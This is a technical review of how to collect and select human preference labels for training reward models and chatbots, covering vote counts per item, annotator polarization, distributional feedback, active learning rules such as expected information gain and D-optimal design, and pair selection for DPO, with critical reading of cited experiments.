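In *More Labels or Cases?*, Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues (2024) recommend collecting many votes on few items, but their goal requires repeated votes. They assumed that each item has one true class, which annotators sometimes get wrong, and tried to infer both the classes and the pattern of mistakes. Using 1,514 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, they estimated, for example, that people call a true contradiction "neutral" 31% of the time.

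If each item gets only one vote and 30% of the votes are "neutral", we can't tell whether 30% of the items are neutral or people are mislabelling items from other classes. Collecting several votes on the same item can help distinguish these cases, because mislabelled items will usually have mixed votes.

To see how much data the method needs, Gruber and colleagues resampled the dataset 50 times at various sizes and refitted the model each time. Two of their designs used the same total of 5,000 labels:

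- With 100 votes on each of 50 items, the estimates varied, but their average was close to the result from the full dataset.
- With 5 votes on each of 1,000 items, the estimates were unstable.

With 1,000 items, 25 votes per item gave fairly stable results, and more than 50 added little. Ordinary data may need fewer votes, because this dataset consists of items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. The method is also a poor fit for preferences. The sentence pairs have a plausible true class because someone wrote each second sentence to follow from, contradict or be neutral towards the first, but in the Pell Grant example neither response is the true winner for everyone.

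### Finding groups that disagree

A developer may want to know whether a split vote reflects a division between groups, such as high-income and low-income families. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied this question for toxic and hateful language. They measured polarization by how far a second peak rises in the distribution of ratings. Suppose 40% of people give a comment 1 out of 5, 30% give it 5, and 10% give each rating in between. The second peak is 20 percentage points above the rating next to it, and dividing that by the main peak's 40% gives a polarization of 0.5. A comment with only one peak scores zero.

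Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos repeatedly drew random sets of annotators and checked how much the measured polarization varied. The estimates became more stable as they added annotators, but only marginally after about 20 per comment, so they conclude that 20 are enough for a reasonably reliable estimate. They could test this only on the DICES datasets, which contain safety ratings of chatbot conversations from roughly 70 to 120 people each, because no others had enough annotators. They caution that they can't tell whether the result holds for other data.

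At about 72 cents a vote, 20 annotators would cost $14.44 per pair, and they might still be too few for a small group. The measure needs at least three people from a group, but a random sample of 20 contains on average only two members of a group that makes up 10% of the population. A developer could deliberately recruit more people from that group. The annotators would have to give grades instead of binary labels, because a second peak can appear only if a less common option lies between it and the main one.

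Labelling more pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose only women find one comment toxic and only men find another toxic. If a researcher pools the ratings of both comments, the two groups look identical, with half of each group's ratings high and half low. Having many annotators doesn't make up for having few ratings per comment. One of the datasets used 17,280 annotators, but most comments had only five ratings. Many of those comments showed polarization that no grouping of their annotators could fully explain.

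Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, used about 3,000 subsamples of seven datasets to test models that predict each annotator's own labels. The number of labels from each annotator mattered most, while the number of items and the number of annotators correlated only weakly with performance. A developer who wants to predict individual people's preferences would therefore do better to ask the same people about more pairs, which also avoids the cost of recruiting and training new ones.

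### The Koroleva and Mikhailova experiment

None of these studies trained a chatbot, but Koroleva and Mikhailova report training one in the manuscript that suggests using active learning to reduce the cost of distributional feedback. The manuscript is unreviewed and its results are unreplicated, so they deserve less weight than the size of the reported gains might suggest.

Between 7 and 10 annotators scored each response from −1 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). Koroleva and Mikhailova trained a reward model to predict the whole distribution of scores, then used it to train a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Their main method trains the chatbot to maximise the mean predicted score. A risk-averse variant maximises the mean minus half the variance, so the chatbot tends to avoid responses that people disagree about.

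Suppose three quarters of people score a response at 0.6 and the rest at −0.8, while everyone scores another response at 0.2. The divisive response has the higher mean, at 0.25, but its variance is 0.37, so its risk-averse score is only 0.07. The main method would select the divisive response, and the risk-averse variant would select the other. A developer who had kept only the average scores could not calculate the risk-averse score.

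The table shows how often evaluators preferred each chatbot's output to a reference model's. It also shows how often there was a "catastrophic response", the manuscript's term for a response that at least one evaluator scored below −0.7.

| Training method | Preferred to the reference | Very bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on binary labels | 72.1% | 4.4% |
| RLHF on averaged scores | 74.9% | 3.8% |
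| Full distribution, main method | 79.2% | 3.4% |
| Full distribution, risk-averse | 77.8% | 3.2% |

The comparison with averaged scores is the most useful because it separates the effect of keeping the distribution from the effect of asking more people. The main method beat ordinary RLHF by 7.1 percentage points. Averaging accounts for 2.8 of those points, and keeping the distribution accounts for the other 4.3. The main method beat averaging by 7.9 points on questions where evaluators disagreed and by 2.2 points on clear-cut questions.

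One would expect that pattern if the spread of opinion mattered, but it is hard to explain how the main method could have produced it, because the chatbot's training used only the mean of the predicted distribution, and the averaged scores already provide a mean. Predicting the whole distribution may have helped the reward model estimate the mean more accurately, but the manuscript does not test this.

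Koroleva and Mikhailova fitted each response's scores with a mixture of three bell curves, which has eight free parameters. With only 7 to 10 scores per response, the fitted shape could be mostly noise. They give no margins of error. They also describe using 50,000 prompts for every method without equalising the number of annotations, so the experiment can't show whether the extra votes helped more than the same number of annotations on new prompts would have.

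The manuscript's headline claim is that its main method cut very bad responses by 27.3%. That figure matches the risk-averse variant, whose rate fell from 4.4% to 3.2%. The main method's rate fell to 3.4%, a cut of 22.7%. Its improvement over averaged scores is only 0.4 percentage points.

The manuscript also makes mistakes about KTO, a method for training on simple approvals and disapprovals. The text expands the initials as "knowledge-tuned opinion", and the reference list gives the KTO paper's title as "Model alignment as opinion modeling". KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, and the KTO paper's subtitle is "Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization". These mistakes don't affect the experiment, but they suggest that nobody checked the manuscript carefully.

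### Other evidence on keeping disagreement

In their work on response times, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues got a 3-point gain by using annotators' agreement. This is better evidence because it comes from a public dataset of chatbot comparisons and an established test. However, their method turns agreement into a measure of preference strength and still gives each response a single score.

Experiments on classification show smaller effects. Kadasi and Singh trained each of their models once on the majority answer and once on the full distribution of votes. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the best accuracy was higher with the full distribution in 10 cases, lower in 4 and equal in 1. The average difference was 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy here measures only whether the model picks the most popular answer, so it could miss an improvement in predicting how people divide. But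 Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's test on photographs did measure how well models predict that division, and vote shares showed no advantage over single votes.

All of these experiments began with items that already had several votes. They test how best to use those votes, not whether a developer should pay for them.

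## Choosing comparisons to train a reward model

A reward model learns more from some pairs of responses than from others. If one response is clear and the other is gibberish, the model can already predict which one an annotator will prefer, so paying for that label is a waste. Active learning tries to skip such pairs. It needs many candidate pairs to choose from, which is practical because producing a pair costs little compared with paying someone to read it.

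### The active learning loop

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, describe the usual procedure. The developer starts with a small labelled set and a large pool of unlabelled pairs, then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Train the reward model on all the labels collected so far.
2. Score every candidate pair with a selection rule, a formula that estimates how much a label would help.
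3. Pick a batch of high-scoring pairs that are not too similar to one another.
4. Ask annotators to label the batch.
5. Add the new labels to the training set.

In their experiments, each round started with 500 random prompts and ten responses to each, which gives 45 pairs per prompt and 22,500 in total. From a random 20,000 of these, the selection rule picked between 125 and 1,000 pairs, depending on the experiment.

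The reward model was a small network that took as input embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Retraining it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes, far less time than retraining a whole language model after every batch would take.

### Predictive entropy and expected information gain

The simplest selection rule picks the pairs whose result the model is least able to predict. If the model gives the first response a probability $p$ of winning, the predictive entropy in bits is

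$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of a predicted preference is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at 0% or 100%, so choosing the pairs with the highest entropy selects those with predictions closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% can come from either model uncertainty or annotator disagreement, and entropy is the same in both cases.

Expected information gain is meant to separate them. It needs several versions of the reward model that all fit the existing labels, such as an ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data. If the $M$ members of the ensemble predict $p_1, \dots, p_M$, with an average of $\bar p$, the gain from a label is

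$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the vote. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if we knew which member was right. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the members. Researchers often call this rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

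Here is the calculation for two pairs and an ensemble of two.

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 predicts | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Member 2 predicts | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the members | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Expected information gain | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

On pair B, a vote for the first response is nine times as likely if member 1 is right as if member 2 is right. If the two were equally credible beforehand, such a vote makes the odds 9 to 1 in favour of member 1. On pair A, the two members agreed on the probability of each result, so a vote either way leaves the odds between them unchanged.

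A pair that divides people can therefore give the reward model no new information. In the Pell Grant example, suppose both members have learned from similar pairs that 75% of people prefer the first response. The entropy is 0.81 bits, high enough for the entropy rule to choose this pair over many others. But the expected information gain is zero, because both members already predict the split that another vote would be drawn from.

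However, the gain can also be zero when the model hasn't learned the split. If two members give every response the same score, both will predict 50% on every pair, and no pair will appear worth labelling. Expected information gain is only useful if the members disagree where they lack data.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared selection rules on 12 simulated control tasks, such as making a virtual robot walk, using five ways of representing the model's uncertainty. They generated the preference labels from the tasks' known rewards and allowed 60 questions per task. Expected information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five representations. When they switched to labels from crowdworkers, none of the five representations predicted preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute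 this to differences between the workers, since they designed their method to learn one person's preferences.

### Why near-ties are informative

Under the Bradley-Terry model, how much a vote tells us about the lead $d$ depends on two things. One is how much the probability of winning changes when the lead changes:

$$\frac{dp}{dd} = \frac{e^{-d}}{(1+e^{-d})^2} = p(1-p).$$

The other is the noise in a single vote, whose variance is also $p(1-p)$. The standard measure of what a vote reveals, called the Fisher information, is the square of the sensitivity divided by the noise:

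$$I(d) = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p).$$

This weight is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9. One vote on an evenly matched pair is worth about 2.8 votes on a pair where 90% of people agree, and about 25 votes on a pair where 99% agree. With 100 votes on a single pair, the standard error of the estimated lead would be 0.20 at an even split and 0.33 at 90% agreement. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which one can learn little about either player's strength.

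Votes near a tie are the most informative for estimating the lead in score. They are also the noisiest, but the probability is most sensitive to the lead there, and that effect outweighs the noise. A developer who instead wants to measure how the population divides on a pair learns the least per vote near a tie, because the information one vote gives about the vote share $p$ is $1/[p(1-p)]$, which is smallest at an even split.

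### Differences in features and D-optimal design

A vote between two copies of the same response is a tie, but the reward model learns nothing from it. For a comparison to be informative, the responses also need to differ in ways the model can use.

The last layer of a reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of features, $r = \theta^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the list of weights. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the lead is $\theta^\top \Delta$. A vote then gives information about the weights only in the direction of $\Delta$, and the amount is the matrix

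$$p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, picks the batch $\mathcal{B}$ that maximises the determinant of the total:

$$\det\left(\sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top\right).$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of weights is consistent with the data. For example, suppose responses have two features, accuracy and friendliness. The batch already contains one evenly matched pair, whose responses differ by 1 in accuracy and not at all in friendliness. The table compares three candidates for the second pair.

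| Candidate | Difference in accuracy, friendliness | Predicted $p$ | Entropy | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A similar pair | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Two almost identical responses | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.99 bits | 0.0006 |
| A pair that differs in friendliness | 0, 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 bits | 0.0225 |

Ranking the candidates by entropy reverses the order given by D-optimal design. The pair that differs in friendliness has the most predictable result, but it is the only one that provides much information about the weight on friendliness.

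D-optimal design is closely related to expected information gain. If the uncertainty about the weights is normally distributed, its entropy depends on the logarithm of this determinant, so maximising the determinant also minimises the entropy. A version that Shen and colleagues call "past-aware" includes the information from labels the developer already has, to avoid collecting the same information twice.

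Checking every possible batch of 500 pairs from 20,000 would take far too long. Shen and colleagues instead calculate how much the determinant for the whole pool would change if each pair counted slightly more or less, and take the pairs with the largest effect. They keep the layers below the last one fixed while choosing pairs, then retrain the whole reward model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cautions that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

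### Labelling only what is still undecided

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design and similar methods can waste labels on uncertainty that doesn't matter. Their goal is to predict the winner of every pair, so they care only whether each lead is above or below zero. For each pair, they calculate an estimated lead $\hat d$ and a confidence interval that extends a distance $D$ on either side. They then select the pair with the largest value of

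$$D - |\hat d|.$$

Suppose pair C has an estimated lead of 3, give or take 2, and pair D has an estimated lead of 0.2, give or take 0.5. Choosing the pair with the widest interval would select pair C, even though its whole interval is above zero and the winner is therefore already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule selects pair D, because it assigns a value of 0.3 to pair D and −1 to pair C.

They prove that the savings can be large in an artificial case where each pair depends on its own separate feature. If 99 pairs have a lead of 1 and one has a lead of 0.1, a rule based only on the width of the intervals gives every pair roughly as many labels as the hardest one needs, so the total is proportional to $100/0.1^2$, or 10,000. Their rule stops labelling the easy pairs early, which reduces this to $100 + 1/0.1^2$, or 200. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors. The advantage should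 be smaller for real pairs, which share many features, because a label on one also helps with others.

Collecting votes until the interval for the lead excludes zero is a questionable goal. At a lead of 0.1, 52.5% of people prefer the first response, so choosing the wrong winner would do little harm. But if the model could learn about this pair only from votes on it, it would take about 1,600 votes for the lead to be twice its standard error, which would cost over $1,100 at 72 cents each. A developer might do better to stop once the interval is narrow, even if it still includes zero.

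### Experiments on chatbot responses

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that active learning reduces the number of human labels needed. The table compares its experiment with those of Shen and colleagues and of Zhao and Jun. All three groups counted labels but not the time annotators would need to produce them.

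| Experiment | Source of the labels | Best selection rule | Saving compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | People, from stored datasets | Information gain plus a bonus for new prompts | 33% on Reddit posts, 68% on news articles |
| Shen and colleagues | Existing reward models | D-optimal design | Learning curves only |
| Zhao and Jun | People, from a stored dataset, and a simulation | Interval width minus estimated lead | Learning curves only |

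**Summaries of Reddit posts.** Melo and colleagues used pairs of summaries that people had already compared. They hid the labels and revealed each one only when a selection rule chose that pair from a pool of about 93,000. The reward model was an ensemble of small networks on top of a language model with 7 billion parameters.

Expected information gain alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. When Melo and colleagues added a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen, the combination needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict votes equally well. The reduction was similar with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters. It was 68% on news articles, a type of text absent from the training data.

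A 33% saving on 10,000 labels is worth about $2,400 in the worked example. However, Melo and colleagues also used a validation set of 33,083 labelled pairs to decide when to stop training, which is more than the roughly 24,000 labels they acquired with any of their rules. If a developer had to pay for both sets, a 33% saving on the 24,000 would reduce the total cost by only 14%. A smaller validation set might work as well, but it would still add to the cost.

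**Helpful and harmless responses.** Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of selecting pairs, including random selection, a rule that prefers large predicted gaps in quality, and two versions of D-optimal design. They used three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each run five times. To test a reward model, they had it rank 500 responses to each prompt, then checked the ranking and the quality of the top-ranked response. Both versions of D-optimal design did better than the other methods and varied less between runs. Both worked better with smaller batches.

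The entropy rule improved the most when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. This fits the argument about features, because two responses with the same score may well be nearly identical if they answer the same prompt, but can differ a great deal if they answer different prompts.

All the labels in this experiment came from reward models, which give each response a single score, so the labels couldn't contain a lasting split like the one in the Pell Grant example. Selection could be harder with real annotators, because their votes may not fit any single set of scores.

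**Stored human preferences.** Zhao and Jun tested their rule on a public dataset of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They trained only the last layer of a reward model, requested labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. With their rule, the model predicted held-out votes more accurately than with random selection or any of four other rules. D-optimal design did well early on but improved little later. A rule that picks the pairs closest to a tie started slowly but eventually almost caught up. Zhao and Jun's formula combines these two ideas, since $D$ measures the uncertainty and $|\hat d|$ measures the distance from a tie.

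They also tested whether the reward models could pick the best of eight responses, with two larger reward models as judges. Their rule performed better at every budget, but some confidence intervals included zero.

The theory assumes that a near-tie can be given a fresh vote, but this dataset has only one fixed vote per pair. The simulation allowed new votes and contained 60 easy pairs and 40 near-ties. In every near-tie, the two items differed in the same direction. The rule that picks the closest pairs used most of its labels on those 40, which gave little information about the other directions. It did much worse than every other method, including random selection.

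### Larger claims and live annotators

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much larger reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their system at Google DeepMind used fewer than 20,000 labels to match standard RLHF with 200,000. The system generates 16 responses to each prompt and uses an ensemble to estimate which two would be most informative to compare. The researchers estimate the gains in earlier work at two to five times.

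The tenfold gain can't be attributed to selection alone. The new system also updates the chatbot after every 64 labels, so annotators always compare responses from its latest version, while the standard method collects all its labels on responses from the original chatbot. A simulator, a large reward model trained on real human feedback, provided the labels and also judged the finished chatbots. Asghari and colleagues also project, by extrapolation, a thousandfold gain at a million labels.

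Experiments in which an algorithm chooses questions for live annotators are much rarer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) reports one in robotics. People often teach a robot some aspects of a task better than others, so the robot asked about those that earlier teaching had left unclear. It also told people what to pay attention to when they answered. In a user study, choosing questions this way and adding the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned. In simulation, the question selection did up to 30.8% better than standard active learning when the robot could ask only a few questions. The benefit of the explanations is notable because most work on selection treats the wording of the question as fixed.

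### Counting time instead of labels

Using fewer labels doesn't necessarily save money, because the selected pairs may take longer to judge. People decide more slowly on near-ties, although this matters little for long responses. If a near-tie raised the decision time in the worked example from 10 to 20 seconds, each label would take 8% longer, so using 33% fewer labels would save 28% of the labeling time.

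Reading time is a bigger risk. If the selected pairs also took 50% longer to read, almost all of the saving would disappear. That could happen if a reward model is less certain about long, complicated responses. None of the three experiments on chatbot responses can rule this out, because they counted only labels.

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, show how much the measure of cost can matter. They compared three types of question for training a classifier to label words as positive or negative. They timed crowdworkers on each type, then used simulated annotators to see how many questions the classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy. The last column is the time per question multiplied by the number of questions.

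| Question | Time per answer | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick the most positive or negative of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark where the positive ones end | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking reduced the number of questions by 85% but the total time by only 42%. It needed less than half as many questions as picking one word, yet took slightly longer. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore select questions by expected information per second, which reduced the total time by more than 57% compared with active learning that used only single labels. The same rule could work for pairs of responses, since a developer can estimate reading time from their length. However, single words take almost no time to read, so these timings are weak evidence about long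 texts.

### How selection goes wrong

**Poor uncertainty estimates.** Every selection rule above except random selection depends on the model's own predictions, which are least reliable at the start, when the model has few labels. An ensemble doesn't fully solve this, because its members usually share the same underlying language model and training labels, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Melo and colleagues think biased uncertainty estimates are one reason expected information gain failed on the Reddit posts. A larger language model did not fix the problem.

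**Redundant batches.** The other reason they give is that the rule scores each pair separately, so near-copies of a high-scoring pair also score high. One label might settle them all, but the model can't learn from it until annotators have finished the batch. When Melo and colleagues used information gain alone, only about 70% of the prompts in each batch were distinct. When they added a bonus for new prompts, nearly every batch had no repeats.

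Smaller batches also reduce repetition, but they are awkward to organise. At the pace of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators, batches of 125 would require retraining the model and choosing new pairs three to five times each working day.

**Outliers.** A rule that rewards novelty can fill a batch with garbled text, because such text is unlike the model's training data. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their bonus for new prompts has this weakness and compare it to the "noisy TV" problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent that seeks novelty gets stuck watching random static. D-optimal design could have a similar problem, since it favours large differences in features, and a corrupted response may differ greatly from a normal one. A developer can filter out obvious garbage before scoring the pool, but a strict filter may also remove the unusual prompts that active learning is meant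 to find.

In all three experiments on chatbot responses, the model that chose the pairs also learned from them. Another model would have different features and different gaps in its knowledge, so it might learn less from the same pairs than from a random sample. This matters because a developer who spends months collecting a dataset will probably want to train several reward models on it.

Selected pairs also misrepresent how much people disagree. Suppose 20% of ordinary pairs split people evenly, and 90% of people prefer the same response in each of the rest. On average, 82% of people then choose the more popular response. If the selection rule favours evenly split pairs so strongly that they make up 60% of the labelled pairs, that average falls to 66%. A developer who wants to measure disagreement, or to test the finished reward model on typical prompts, also has to pay for labels on a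 separate random sample.

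## Choosing comparisons to train the language model directly

DPO has no separate reward model, so a selection rule for DPO should favour pairs that improve the chatbot's responses, whether or not they make its scores more accurate. Nearly tied pairs are the most informative for estimating how much higher one response scores than the other, but they can be the least useful for teaching the chatbot how to improve.

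### Clear winners and near-ties

Suppose an annotator prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. One step of DPO moves the chatbot's weights in proportion to

$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(d))\left[\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\right],$$

where $d$ is the lead that the chatbot's own probabilities give the preferred response. The part in brackets is the direction that makes $y_w$ more probable and $y_l$ less probable. At the start of training the chatbot is identical to the reference model, so $d$ is 0 and $1-\sigma(d)$ is 0.5 for every pair. A label on a near-tie therefore pushes just as hard as a label on an obvious winner.

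If a fraction $p$ of people prefer the first response, one person's vote pushes towards it with probability $p$ and away from it otherwise. Without $\beta$ and the bracket, the push has mean $p-0.5$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Share preferring the first response | Average push | Noise in one vote | Information about the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
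| 90% | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The last two rows are good choices for changing a chatbot, although they are poor choices for estimating a lead. Learning that two responses are equally good makes a reward model more accurate, but it does not train a chatbot to favor either one.

A pair with a clear winner also stops being useful once the chatbot has learned to prefer that winner, because $1-\sigma(d)$ shrinks as $d$ grows. The best pair for DPO therefore has a large gap in quality that the chatbot's probabilities don't yet reflect.

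### Selecting pairs with large gaps

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduces two selection rules built around large gaps in quality between responses. Both rules draw on the Delta Learning Hypothesis (Geng and colleagues, 2025), the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either one is.

For each prompt, 30 openly available models, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each wrote a response. An ensemble of small networks on top of an existing reward model estimated each response's score and a plausible range around it. A selection rule picked two of the 30 responses for labelling, and the ensemble was retrained after every 64 prompts. The four invented responses below show how the rules work.

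| Response | Estimated score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| B | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| C | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| D | 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 |

DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. Here that is B and C, with a gap of 5.5, although A and C have the largest gap between estimates. Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) draws a random score for each response from its range and takes the response with the highest score, then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. It would pair C with A, B or D. A rule that picks the comparison with the most uncertain result would choose B and D, and a rule for finding the best response would compare A, B and D with one another.

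A large language model, Qwen3 235B, labelled all the pairs in this experiment instead of people. It scored each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was labelled as preferred. In a separate check on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot responses, the model agreed with human annotators 62.7% of the time.

Melikidze and colleagues used each rule to build a dataset from about 60,000 prompts, then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset. The table shows the average gap in the judge's scores, the chatbot's average gain on four benchmarks after DPO, and the gain on RewardBench 2 for a reward model trained on the same pairs. Gains are in percentage points.

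| Pair selected | Responses to score per prompt | Gap | Chatbot | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four and one of the others | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Most uncertain result | 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses likely to be best | 2 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
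| Likely best response and its closest rival | 2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Every rule with an average gap above 1.5 improved the chatbot by at least 11 points, and none of the others improved it by as much as 5. The two rules designed to find the best response did find good ones, but both responses in their pairs averaged above 4.5 out of 5, so DPO had little difference to learn from.

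Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced a better chatbot than training on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the best-of-four rule, or by any of the three rules that target uncertain results or the best response. The claim that active selection can match or beat other methods with one-sixth of the labelled data is based on this result. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full original dataset.

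DRTS and DeltaUCB may not produce better reward models than random selection does. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the two methods averaged gains of 27.7 and 28.2 points on RewardBench 2, about the same as the 27.8 for random selection. Their chatbot gains also fell, to 11.4 and 10.1 points, but were still more than twice the gain from random selection. This fits the argument that large gaps are more useful for changing a chatbot than for estimating scores.

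More than half of the chatbot's advantage over random selection came from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the responses. Without that benchmark, DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random selection.

The method's ensemble was also built on top of a *Skywork-Reward-V2* model, which had already learned a lot about preferences. The one-sixth figure doesn't count the labels used to train that model. A developer working in a new language or a specialist field might not have such a good model to start from.

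The largest chatbot gain came from a rule that needs no labels because it assumes that the response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is better than the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. If the better response is that predictable, paying a person to confirm it may be a waste. But the same pairs trained a poor reward model, and the rule did much worse with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. DRTS and DeltaUCB remained among the best methods with both alternatives.

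### Selecting pairs by their gradients

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, do not look for large gaps. Their rule selects pairs that would change the chatbot in ways earlier pairs have not. For each response, they calculate the gradient of the DPO score, which records how the score would respond to a small change in each of the chatbot's weights. If $g$ is the difference between two responses' gradients, the rule picks the pair with the largest value of

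$$\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g},$$

where the matrix $V$ adds up $gg^\top$ for the pairs already selected. Suppose $V$ is 100 in one direction and 1 in another. A pair with a difference of length 1 gets a value of 0.1 in the well-covered direction and 1 in the other. This closely resembles the past-aware version of D-optimal design, but the features come from the chatbot itself. To make the calculation affordable, Lin and colleagues compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers.

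They tested the rule on chatbots with 2, 4 and 7 billion parameters, using Reddit summaries and long answers to questions. In each round, the chatbot wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the rule selected 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. Chatbots trained on these pairs generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by two earlier active learning methods, although the results were close for the largest chatbot on Reddit summaries by the end of training.

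The experiment used the same reward models, trained on human preferences, to label the comparisons and to score the finished chatbots. It therefore shows that selection raised the chatbots' scores from those reward models, which is weaker evidence than an independent test would give.

Lin and colleagues also found that the best training data depends on the chatbot. They fine-tuned two copies of one model on different examples, then trained each copy separately on the same three preference datasets. One dataset gave the highest win rate for one copy and the lowest for the other. Pairs selected for one chatbot may therefore be less useful for another, as with reward models.

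### Preference variance

A developer can also decide which prompts are worth labelling before choosing any pairs. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, propose doing this by sampling several responses from the chatbot and using a reward model to predict the winner of each possible pair. If $\hat p$ is the predicted probability that one response beats another, the preference variance of a prompt is the average of

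$$(\hat p-0.5)^2$$

over all pairs of its responses. It ranges from 0 to 0.25.

Despite its name, preference variance measures variation in a model's predictions, not disagreement between annotators. If annotators split evenly on every pair and the reward model predicts this correctly, $\hat p$ is always 0.5 and the variance is zero. A pair with a predicted winner at 99% contributes 0.24 to the variance. High preference variance therefore identifies prompts with clear predicted winners, where annotators would probably agree.

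Guo and colleagues prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. A prompt with zero variance therefore produces no gradient on average, but this upper limit doesn't show that high-variance prompts produce large or useful gradients. The proof also uses the chatbot's own current predictions, whereas the practical method uses a fixed reward model. A second theorem accounts for this difference by adding error terms to the variance, but those terms could easily exceed 0.25 and make the limit uninformative.

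Guo and colleagues trained two chatbots on each of two datasets, using the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, or the half with the lowest variance. A reward model chose the winning and losing responses. Chatbots trained on the highest-variance half scored 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, than those trained on the random half. Selecting high-variance prompts also beat selecting the prompts with the largest gap between any two responses, by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the same measure.

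In their most striking result, training on 10% of UltraFeedback gave an adjusted win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They describe the labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data, with a model judge scoring the responses. The result is therefore weak evidence that the method reduces the number of human labels needed. The comparison is also with the full dataset rather than a random 10% of it, so some of the benefit could come from training on less data.

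### When random selection does as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from active selection. They tested it in online DPO, where the chatbot writes new responses throughout training. Their rule, based on earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues (2024), has two stages:

1. The chatbot writes $M$ responses to each prompt. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as $-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\log\pi(y^{(m)} \mid x)$.
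2. Among the responses to those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest gap in score according to the chatbot's own probabilities.

This entropy measures how unpredictable the chatbot's wording is, not how unpredictable an annotator's choice is. Log-probabilities add up over every token, so the formula also favours prompts that produce long responses. Human annotators would take longer to read the resulting pairs of responses.

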